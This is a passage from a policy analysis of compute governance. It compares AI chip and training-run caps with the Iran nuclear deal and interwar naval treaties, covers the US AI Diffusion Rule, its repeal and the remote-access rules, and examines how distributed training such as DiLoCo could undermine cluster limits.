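In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. This nuclear agreement limited capacity, stock and activity together. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power stations and to about 90% for weapons.

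The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for ten years, compared with about 19,000 installed before. For 15 years, it also limited Iran's enriched uranium stock to 300 kilograms, measured as uranium gas, and its enrichment level to 3.67%.

The Obama administration said it aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time, here the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. No single limit could do that. Most of the work of enrichment goes into the early steps, when nearly all the material is still unwanted uranium-238, so a country with a stock of enriched uranium has already done much of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium. By the standard formula for enrichment work, uranium at 3.67% has had about 73% of the work needed to reach 90%, and uranium at 20% has had about 92%.

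The table gives rough breakout times for 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, assuming that each centrifuge does 0.8 units of enrichment work per year and that the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. The times don't include rearranging the machines.

| Limits in force | Centrifuges | Starting stock | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5,060 | 300 kg at 3.67% | 11–12 months |
| No limit on centrifuges | 19,000 | 300 kg at 3.67% | 3 months |
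| No limit on stock | 5,060 | over 1,100 kg at 3.67% | 4 months |
| No limit on enrichment level | 5,060 | 300 kg at 20% | 5 weeks |

Dropping any one of the limits cuts the time to four months or less. The negotiators also specified the type of centrifuge, since a newer model does several times as much work, and required the surplus machines to be kept in storage monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Unlike the naval powers, Iran had to accept continuous inspection of its enrichment sites.

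The deal lasted only a few years. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and in July 2019 Iran exceeded the stock limit and then the enrichment limit. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. IAEA inspectors measured and reported these breaches, so other governments knew which limits Iran had broken and by how much, but this did not restore the agreement.

In the AI analogy, which is again an inference, centrifuges correspond to chips and the enrichment level corresponds to a run cap. The stock of enriched uranium corresponds to models that developers have already trained, because the saved parameters preserve training that nobody has to repeat. Scher and colleagues address this completed training with their limit on post-training. But a government can weigh uranium and ship it abroad, as Iran did with most of its stock, while anyone who holds a model's parameters can copy them at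 almost no cost. A cap on the stock of models would therefore be much harder to enforce than one on uranium, and an agreement would have to rely more on limits on chips and training runs.

### Where ships differ from chips

Advocates of AI treaties make only modest claims for the naval precedent. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI about a treaty proposal, cites historical agreements only to show that states have done similar things before, and warns against treating an AI treaty as normal business.

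The defence website 19FortyFive called battleships "easy to define and hard to hide". Building one took years, a large slipway and thousands of workers. Even so, Japan hid the battleship *Musashi* behind rope screens while building it in Nagasaki. Other navies knew that Japan was building battleships, but they did not learn the true size of *Musashi*'s class, more than 60,000 tons, until after the war. An AI data centre is also large and uses a great deal of power, but it looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model or serving customers, and a few thousand chips can fit in an ordinary building.

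Ships were also slow to build. The Washington treaty let a navy lay down a replacement three years before the old ship reached the end of its term, which suggests that a battleship took about three years to build. Two years' notice therefore gave rivals time to respond before a new fleet existed. Finke estimates that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and he bases his notice period on that figure. Chips already in storage would shorten the warning further.

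The third difference is that AI chips also have civilian uses. Only governments bought battleships, so capping them cost private industry little beyond shipyard orders. The naval negotiators faced a similar problem with merchant ships, which a navy could arm in wartime. They banned peacetime preparations for arming these ships, except for strengthening decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. That rule applied to visible features, whereas an AI chip has no feature that marks its use as civilian or military.

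Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the naval treaties and their contemporaries restricted particular weapons but not the underlying technology. They compare a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century ban on industrialisation. They suggest that states limit what outsiders can observe, and name large-scale computing hardware as one candidate. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research institute, calls it a category error to apply counting and capping to AI at all. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and the competition as one over industrial inputs, including computing power and chip factories. Yet states can count chips and factories, as the naval powers counted ships, so this argument is stronger against limits on AI systems than against limits on hardware.

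The R Street Institute objects that there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". It correctly notes that a model's parameter count does not track what the model can do, but H100-equivalents are a closer match, because they measure the hardware, as tonnage measured the hull. Tonnage was itself a poor guide to fighting power, and it became a worse one as aircraft improved. The Washington negotiators expected some change of this kind and scheduled a conference after eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments". In the meantime, the treaty limited carriers' tonnage but not their aircraft, which became faster, heavier and better armed every few years.

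## Country quotas for chips under the US AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the United States set limits on other countries' total AI chips as a condition of selling to them. It did so unilaterally, whereas the naval powers negotiated their tonnage limits at Washington and London. The regulation, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs American export controls. The rule is the clearest attempt so far to set a numerical limit on the chips a country may have, though BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

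A seller's quota works only if buyers can't easily buy from someone else. BIS already claimed control over many advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and the rule extended that claim to shipments of those chips anywhere in the world.

### Three groups of countries

BIS divided the world into three groups. An exempt group of 18 close partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could keep buying chips almost freely. A barred group, made up of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea), stayed under the existing near-total ban. Every other country fell into a middle group and got a quota. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts the middle group at about 120 countries. The group included India, Israel, Poland and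 the United Arab Emirates, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025).

BIS exempted countries whose governments had measures against the diversion of advanced technology and where local firms were likely to use AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. The exemption also depended on where a company had its headquarters, so an Indian company's data centre in Germany did not qualify.

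Each middle-group country could install chips with a combined 790 million TPP from 2025 to the end of 2027, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,840 TPP each. BIS could raise the quota by up to 100% for a country whose government gave assurances about protecting the chips. The base quota was the same for every middle-group country, so India, with 1.4 billion people, got as much as Iceland, with about 400,000.

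The table converts the rule's main figures. The last column gives the training computation that the chips could do in 90 days at 40% of peak speed if their owner put them all in one cluster.

| Provision | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country quota, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | 1.5×10^26 |
| Country quota, doubled | 1,580,000,000 | 99,700 | 3.1×10^26 |
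| Approved company, per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 1.2×10^26 |
| Approved company, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,700 | 9.8×10^26 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 5.2×10^24 |

These limits are generous compared with the drafts that would cap training runs. BIS wanted middle-group countries to be able to develop any model below the frontier. A country that pooled its whole quota could have trained a 10^26 FLOP model in about two months. Even a single buyer using only the small-order exemption could have exceeded the 10^24 FLOP threshold for the training ban in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about 17 days.

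### The allowances outside the quota

The rule's cap of 50,000 chips per country applied only to buyers without special approval from BIS, though news reports often described it as a general cap.

A data-centre company from any country outside the barred group could apply for "national" approval, which required its site, staff and suppliers to meet American security standards. An approved company got its own allowance in each country where BIS approved it. The allowance rose every quarter, from 40,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these figures about 12 months behind its forecast of the largest training clusters. Several approved companies could operate in one country, each with a full allowance. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that their chips did not count against the country's quota.

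Companies with headquarters in the United States or the exempt group could apply for "universal" approval, which covered data centres almost anywhere outside the barred group. BIS set their limits as shares of each company's total AI computing power rather than as fixed quantities. A company could place at most 25% outside the United States and the exempt group, and at most 7% in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud provider with 2 million H100-equivalents could have put 140,000 of them in India, nearly three times India's own quota, without using any of that quota.

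The small-order exemption let any buyer outside the barred group receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, with paperwork but no licence. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) defines the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its allowance through subsidiaries. BIS planned to count the chips it licensed against the country quotas, so these orders appear to have fallen outside them. Thirty buyers in one country using the full exemption could have imported as much in one year as the country's quota allowed in three years.

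Nobody could have worked out in advance how many chips a middle-group country would end up with, because the total depended mostly on how many companies BIS approved. The quota gave companies a reason to seek approval, a purpose BIS stated in the rule. Hughes Hubbard & Reed told clients that approval could bring more than six times the computing power allotted to their country, and that companies without it were now competing for the quota.

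### Counting by purchase order

BIS would have counted chips through sales records. Exporters would have had to attach a firm purchase order to each licence application and state the total TPP. BIS would have presumed approval until the licences for a country reached its quota, then refused further applications. Chips that failed, went missing or left through resale would no longer have counted toward the quota. BIS also set up a public page to show how much of its quota each country had used.

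Counting toward the quota started on 13 January 2025. Chips already in a country did not count, so the quota limited additions to national holdings more than the holdings themselves. It also did not count chips outside American jurisdiction or smuggled chips. A supplier can tolerate these gaps because it mainly wants to know where its own exports went. A treaty that capped total holdings would need an initial inventory of chips, which sales records cannot provide.

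### Model weights and the 10^26 threshold

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published the weights) trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not, unlike in Aguirre's proposal. The requirement also covered weights that foreign developers trained on chips under American jurisdiction.

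The rule's control on model weights restricted only where the weights could go. It did not cap training runs, so a developer could train a model of any size and sell access to it worldwide through an online interface. Companies from the exempt group could generally store weights anywhere outside the barred group if they met security conditions. For recipients from the middle group, BIS would presume that license applications should be denied.

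BIS was stricter about model weights than about chips because weights are so easy to copy that a single theft could be impossible to undo. Like MIRI, it used training computation as a proxy for capability, partly because developers decide the amount before training starts. BIS said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

The threshold could also rise without new regulation. BIS exempted all open-weight models (those with published weights) and any closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best open-weight one. If somebody published a model as good as a typical closed model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, every closed model trained with less computation than that would be exempt. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

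Under the rule, an open model that received further training also counted as a new, controlled model once that training exceeded 2×10^25 FLOP or 25% of the original model's training computation, whichever was higher. This allowance raises the same problem of training in instalments as Scher and colleagues' limit on post-training.

### Objections and replies

The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule. The rule put ten EU members in the exempt group and the other 17 in the middle group, although the EU is a single market. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish ministers also protested.

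Chip firms objected to losing sales, and Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken America's position in AI. According to TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports*, chip designers and cloud companies lobbied against it for months, warning that tight limits would send customers to Chinese suppliers. Other critics objected to the amount of control. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by Harithas (2025) for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a shift from simple restrictions on China and a few other countries to a "sweeping, interventionist framework". The rule governed who could import chips, how many, where they could put them and how they had to guard them.

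Most of the arguments for the rule appear in its own text. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, so BIS thought it had to see every large sale, wherever the buyer was. It also wanted the biggest training clusters to be in places with a low risk of theft or diversion. BIS argued that the rule would barely affect ordinary customers, because small orders needed no licence and online access to models was not restricted.

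The rule's defenders had the stronger argument in the short run that quotas would not push countries toward Chinese suppliers. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under President Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. That left few to sell to countries such as India or Poland. The concern is harder to dismiss in the longer run, because a lasting quota gives every country under it a reason to help a rival supplier grow.

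The rule's defenders had a weaker answer to the complaint that it ranked countries. Each government could see which group it was in, and one in the middle group could at most double its quota by giving assurances. Japan similarly objected to being limited to 60% of American tonnage under the Washington Naval Treaty, but it had taken part in the negotiations.

### Eighteen months from announcement to repeal

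On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, imposed new requirements on companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to second-tier status. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

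Kessler told enforcement officers to ignore the rule until a formal rescission, but the announcement did not repeal it, and the quota stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. The list of countries that had earned a higher quota also stayed, and it was still empty in July 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries* (2025). Older controls, including the licence requirement for China and for much of the Middle East, remained in force, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

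BIS sent a replacement for the Diffusion Rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it by 13 March. BIS had said it planned to rescind only "portions" of the old rule (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the non-enforcement announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

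BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule through an interim final rule, a type of regulation that takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. BIS released the text on 16 November 2026. Law firms say it took effect on publication on 19 November, though The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* described it as taking effect immediately. As of early December 2026, the country quotas, the three groups and the approved-company scheme have no legal force. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

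The quota was therefore in the regulations for 22 months without binding anybody. It still offers some evidence about how to administer such a limit, since BIS wrote a workable definition in TPP that covered chips of different designs and a method of counting that needed no inspectors abroad. Nobody learned whether the count would have stayed accurate or whether buyers would have found ways around it.

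The evidence about whether countries would accept limits is even weaker. The United States limited other countries' chip purchases but not its own holdings, although most of the AI computing capacity shipped since 2022 is in the United States, according to Epoch AI's figures. India's and Poland's resentment of the rule is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to a cap that also applied to the United States. But it does suggest that a ranking imposed from outside will offend even friendly states, even when the limits are generous.

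### The Gulf deals and the H200 rule

The Trump administration replaced the quota, at least in the Gulf, with deals negotiated country by country. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day BIS announced the withdrawal. During the trip, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and the United States and the UAE announced a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, which would be ten times as many each year as the old rule allowed over three years.

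The Commerce Department's first large approvals were smaller. In November 2025 it authorised sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to Humain and G42, an Emirati company. Each chip has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so either approval alone exceeded the 790,000,000 TPP that the unenforced rule still allotted to each country.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. The main chip affected was Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory.

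The new policy limited volume differently, capping total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States, according to the Federal Register. Exporters also had to show that sales to China would not divert factory capacity from American customers, and buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users.

The limit on H200 sales to China is a ratio, as in the naval treaties, but it covers sales of one product, not either country's stock. For every 100,000 H200s that went to American customers, up to 50,000 could go to China, if BIS granted the licences. That equals the whole three-year quota the Diffusion Rule had offered a friendly country such as Poland. Because the ceiling depends on American demand for the H200, it stops growing if American firms switch to newer chips, whatever China wants to buy.

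### Chips that China rents abroad

Neither the Gulf deals nor the H200 rule addressed rented chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of these chips, largely to serve customers in China. In October 2023, BIS had banned exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether renting counted. It had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

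The Diffusion Rule had covered part of this gap. A company buying chips under the main exemption had to certify that it would not, without permission, rent customers from outside the exempt group enough capacity to train a 10^26 FLOP model. This requirement lapsed with the rest of the rule. In May 2025, BIS instead warned that supplying data centres that train models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a banned military use.

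The rule of November 2026 goes much further. Its central provision requires exporters to get a licence if they know that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from the barred group access to more than 12,000,000 TPP (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). This threshold is about 760 H100s, which could do roughly 10^25 FLOP of training in a year. The licence requirement can also apply to chips already installed, if their owner later starts renting them to such a company. Data centres with existing customers of this kind have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

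The rule comes closer to counting chips by use than by location or ownership. It takes into account the direct customer's parent company, as well as customers that train or supply models for Chinese firms. Enforcement depends on questions that suppliers must ask. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre will not provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

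The threshold covers one data centre or several linked ones. According to Katten's summary, sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could apparently stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres. If it found a way to train a single model across them, it would be using 7,000 H100s, and the data centres would be treated as linked only if someone noticed the traffic between them.

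The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt but must report every month. The rule sets no quotas for the five countries, so their governments no longer know how much they may import, only that BIS will decide. BIS also threatened to respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

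The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act without one. The House passed a bill on the subject, but the Senate has not. BIS now says its 2023 rule prohibited this kind of remote rental all along, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice and its request for a new law.

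## Cluster limits and training spread over many sites

Whether two data centres count as one matters as much for a cluster cap as for BIS's rule on rented chips. Until recently the question had little practical importance, because training a large model required a single fast network, and a limit on that network's size also limited the size of the training run. Training methods published since 2023 have weakened this link, and one group of treaty drafters has changed its definition of a cluster in response.

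### Why large runs needed one fast network

In ordinary pre-training, the chips must pool their corrections to the model's parameters at every update. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they update each other several times per second. One slow or broken chip can therefore hold up the whole run, as noted in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper by a Google team.

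Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long ordinary training would take over household connections. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 updates to train. At an upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps), each exchange of corrections would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

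A cluster cap therefore largely limited the size of training runs too. Inspectors did not need to know what a developer was computing, because a small cluster could not finish a large run in a useful time and several small clusters could not share one. Kryś and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, add that single large data centres suited governments because they are easy to detect and belong to few owners. They see this changing because large cloud companies can link their own distant clusters and communities of smaller owners can train a model together over the internet.

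### How DiLoCo works

The best-known low-communication method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It goes through the same round again and again:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of updates, typically several hundred. The sites send each other nothing during this time.
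3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference records the combined effect of all its local updates.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. A second optimiser (the rule that turns corrections into new parameters) applies the average to the shared starting model. It uses momentum, which means that it keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds. Every site then copies the result and begins the next round.

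With k sites, the averaging step is

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ_start − θ_i)

where θ_start is the shared set of parameters at the start of the round and θ_i is the set that site i has reached by the end of it. The fifth step matters more than it might seem, since simply replacing the old model with the average of the new ones worked poorly in the tests.

In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters for 128 rounds of 500 updates. Douillard and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. DiLoCo scored 15.02. Ordinary training with the same time and computation scored 15.30, although its workers communicated 500 times as often. Perplexity rose by only 2.9% when the workers exchanged results every 1,000 updates instead of every 50. The largest model in these tests had only 400 million parameters, so the tests showed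 that the method can work but provided little evidence about large runs.

The table shows the bandwidth saving for a model with 70 billion parameters, assuming each update takes ten seconds. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of corrections is 140 gigabytes. The figures are the average bandwidth each site needs for sending, and it needs about as much again for receiving.

| Exchange | Data sent each time | Time between exchanges | Average bandwidth |
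|---|---|---|---|
| After every update | 140 GB | 10 seconds | 112 Gbps |
| After 100 updates | 140 GB | 17 minutes | 1.1 Gbps |
| After 500 updates | 140 GB | 83 minutes | 224 Mbps |
| After 500 updates, in 4-bit numbers | 35 GB | 83 minutes | 56 Mbps |

The setup in the last row needs 2,000 times less bandwidth than the one in the first. Exchanging data less often accounts for a factor of 500, and using shorter numbers accounts for a factor of four. The threshold of 25 gigabits per second (Gbps) in Scher and colleagues' treaty draft falls between the bandwidths in the first and second rows.

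With DiLoCo, each site still needs enough memory to hold a full copy of the model and the working data for training. Developers can instead split one model between sites, but the sites must then exchange intermediate results during every update, which brings back much of the communication that DiLoCo avoids.

### The largest runs so far

Published runs have grown quickly from a very small base.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Links between sites | Reported loss |
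|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo experiments, 2023 | up to 0.4 billion | 8 in the main test | not an internet run | none against ordinary training |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | up to 14 | internet | 18% of time spent on exchanges |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 2–5 Gbps | none on benchmarks |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | up to 20 | 500 Mbps down, 110 Mbps up | 5.5% of time spent on exchanges |

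*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system scored and rewarded contributions. At least 70 participants took part over the run, about 17 of them in an average round. Each ran at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or roughly 18 H100-equivalents at 16 bits, slightly above Scher and colleagues' threshold of 16. The run used about 4.8×10^23 FLOP in total, half the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft bans a run and 48 times the level at which it requires approval.

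The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on almost twice as much text. It did better on a general-knowledge test (67.1% against 65.6%) and worse on a test of completing everyday scenarios (80.6% against 84.3%). Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models learned from different data, so the comparison shows little more than that the method can produce a respectable model. Not every internet run of this size has done as well. An earlier one, Consilience, produced a 40-billion-parameter model that scored below the much smaller INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues report.

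The bandwidth figures for Covenant-72B also need some caution. Compression shrank each site's update more than 146-fold, to about 2 gigabytes, but each site had to download updates from up to 19 others. Downloading up to about 38 gigabytes would take about ten minutes at 500 Mbps, yet Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds. The figures would roughly fit if the 500 Mbps limit applied separately to each of a site's eight chips, which would give each site several gigabits per second of internet bandwidth.

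Besides the time spent on exchanges, training over many sites loses efficiency because the copies of the model at different sites drift apart, and their average becomes less useful as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI calculates from the scaling experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025) that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the same loss recurred with every further eightfold increase, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times the FLOP of a centralised one.

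Google is developing these methods for a different reason, reliability. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, each group of chips keeps training if another fails, and a central program combines whatever updates arrive in time. The team simulated a run on 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. Conventional training that could continue without the failed chips did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for 16 independent groups. Google DeepMind (2026) then trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. Companies will probably keep improving distributed training for reasons like this, whether or not anyone wants to get round a cluster cap.

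### How far it could scale

Epoch AI found in a December 2025 review that the computation used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. The largest decentralised runs finished by then still used about a thousand times less computation than frontier runs, so at those rates they would need about five and a half years to catch up.

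It treats bandwidth as the smaller obstacle. It estimates that stronger compression could allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1, which used 6×10^22 FLOP. Training computation grows roughly with the square of model size, because larger models also need more data, so a model that size would take about 64 times the FLOP. Sending updates while training continues could add another factor of four, for a total of about 1.5×10^25 FLOP, although developers have not tested all these techniques together at scale.

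Finding enough chips is harder. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, which simulated proteins, peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s. A network that fast could do about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If decentralised AI attracted hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, a run could reach about 3×10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet at frontier scale is technically feasible, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather that much hardware this decade.

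This is reassuring about volunteers and start-ups, but much less so about a government or a large company, which could already own the chips and so would not have to recruit anyone. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, which a developer might choose because no single place could supply the power.

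Europe has a similar motive. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for the research institute RAND, put the continent's operating capacity at about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, against 1.4 million in the United States. Europe's clusters are each too small for frontier training, but distributed training could let them work as one. At 40% of peak for 90 days, 123,000 H100s would do about 4×10^26 FLOP, before any loss from spreading the work. A cluster cap applied to each site separately would not cover such a run.

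### MIRI's simulation and the memory threshold

Scher and colleagues foresaw distributed training, and their draft forbade unmonitored chips from working together above the threshold. In April 2026 MIRI reported that this ban would be hard to enforce. MIRI researcher Robi Rahman had built a simulator that extrapolates the losses measured in published experiments to larger runs. He published the full analysis in May in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026).

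The simulator assumes that every site has fewer than 16 H100-equivalents and only a consumer-grade internet connection, and that a run may last two years. It multiplies the raw computation by a series of penalty factors. Infrequent exchange removes between 2% and 10%, and compression about 1%. In most of the simulated runs, the largest penalty comes from averaging many copies of the model, which leaves between 15% and 90% of the work useful. The simulator then deducts more if the model is too small for the amount of training it receives, which tends to happen because small sites cannot hold large models.

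Rahman finds that distributed runs could pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, with hardware costing a few million dollars. Passing 10^26 would take billions of dollars. At 10^25, the hardware would cost about three times as much as for a run in one cluster. The quality penalty becomes severe at the top of the range, where a distributed run equivalent to 10^26 FLOP by the other measures would produce a model about as good as a well-proportioned one trained in one cluster with 2×10^25 FLOP.

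The two-year assumption has an awkward implication for treaties. Developers don't normally train one model for years, because a competitor who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money would overtake them. Rahman uses an earlier Epoch AI formula for the longest run worth doing:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the annual growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman estimates that T would be about two years under a treaty that slowed all three. A cluster cap works by making large runs slow, so it is somewhat less effective if the treaty succeeds in slowing everyone else.

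The simulation exposed a gap in the draft, which measured clusters by arithmetic speed and ignored memory. Some chips have much more memory for their speed than an H100, so a site under the speed limit could hold a much larger model than the drafters had assumed. MIRI responded by adding a memory limit. A cluster now falls under the treaty's registration and monitoring rules if it exceeds either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes.

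MIRI says the change nearly doubles the cost of an illicit frontier-scale run and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. The May paper estimates a smaller cost increase, roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the same fivefold increase in sites. The extra sites probably matter more than the extra money, since each one needs equipment, premises and visiting technicians, any of which could expose the operation. Rahman says the memory test does not make evasion impossible. The test should place little burden on legitimate users, because ordinary research workstations and single AI servers fall well below its threshold.

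These estimates rest on limited evidence. The main penalties come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and the simulator extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Some of its assumptions, such as an unlimited supply of fresh training text, make evasion look easier. Its initial assumption about compression had the opposite effect, since Covenant-72B achieved much stronger compression than the simulator first assumed. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact values above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

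### Limits on the links between chips

A treaty could also allow large clusters but restrict how fast their chips can exchange data. An interconnect limit caps the bandwidth between small groups of chips, so that each group can serve a finished model to customers but cannot easily be combined with the others to train a new one. Scher and colleagues' draft lets its technical body slow these links in monitored clusters.

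Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, explain why training a model requires much more bandwidth than serving it. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, produces 1.34 terabytes of corrections per update. At ten seconds per update, each group of chips must send more than 100 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips serving the same model mainly receives questions and returns text, which takes about 1.4 megabytes per second, or roughly 100,000 times less.

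A project supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI tested the idea on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each and a 100 Gbps link between them. A small program on each machine recorded its network traffic and sent the readings to a central database, which raised an alert when traffic passed a threshold. The tests covered chat, image and video models as well as training.

| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
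|---|---|
| Answering text queries | about 10 kilobytes per second |
| Generating images | bursts of up to 700 kilobytes per second |
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes per second |
| DiLoCo, one exchange per 500 updates | almost none, with bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second |

A threshold of 1 megabyte per second separated all training from all serving. DiLoCo cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still set off the alert. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard cap at the same level would keep the forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time. At 1 megabyte per second, a single uncompressed exchange would take more than four hours for their 8-billion-parameter model and 39 hours for the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

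The result is encouraging for such a small test, but the real margin between training and serving is narrower than the one measured, because the test used four chips, models far below the frontier, and a version of DiLoCo without the heavy compression of Covenant-72B. The threshold would also have to be looser in practice, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 already need more than 1 megabyte per second. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit, so operators would need an exception for that. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could falsify its reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge this and suggest secure hardware as a remedy.

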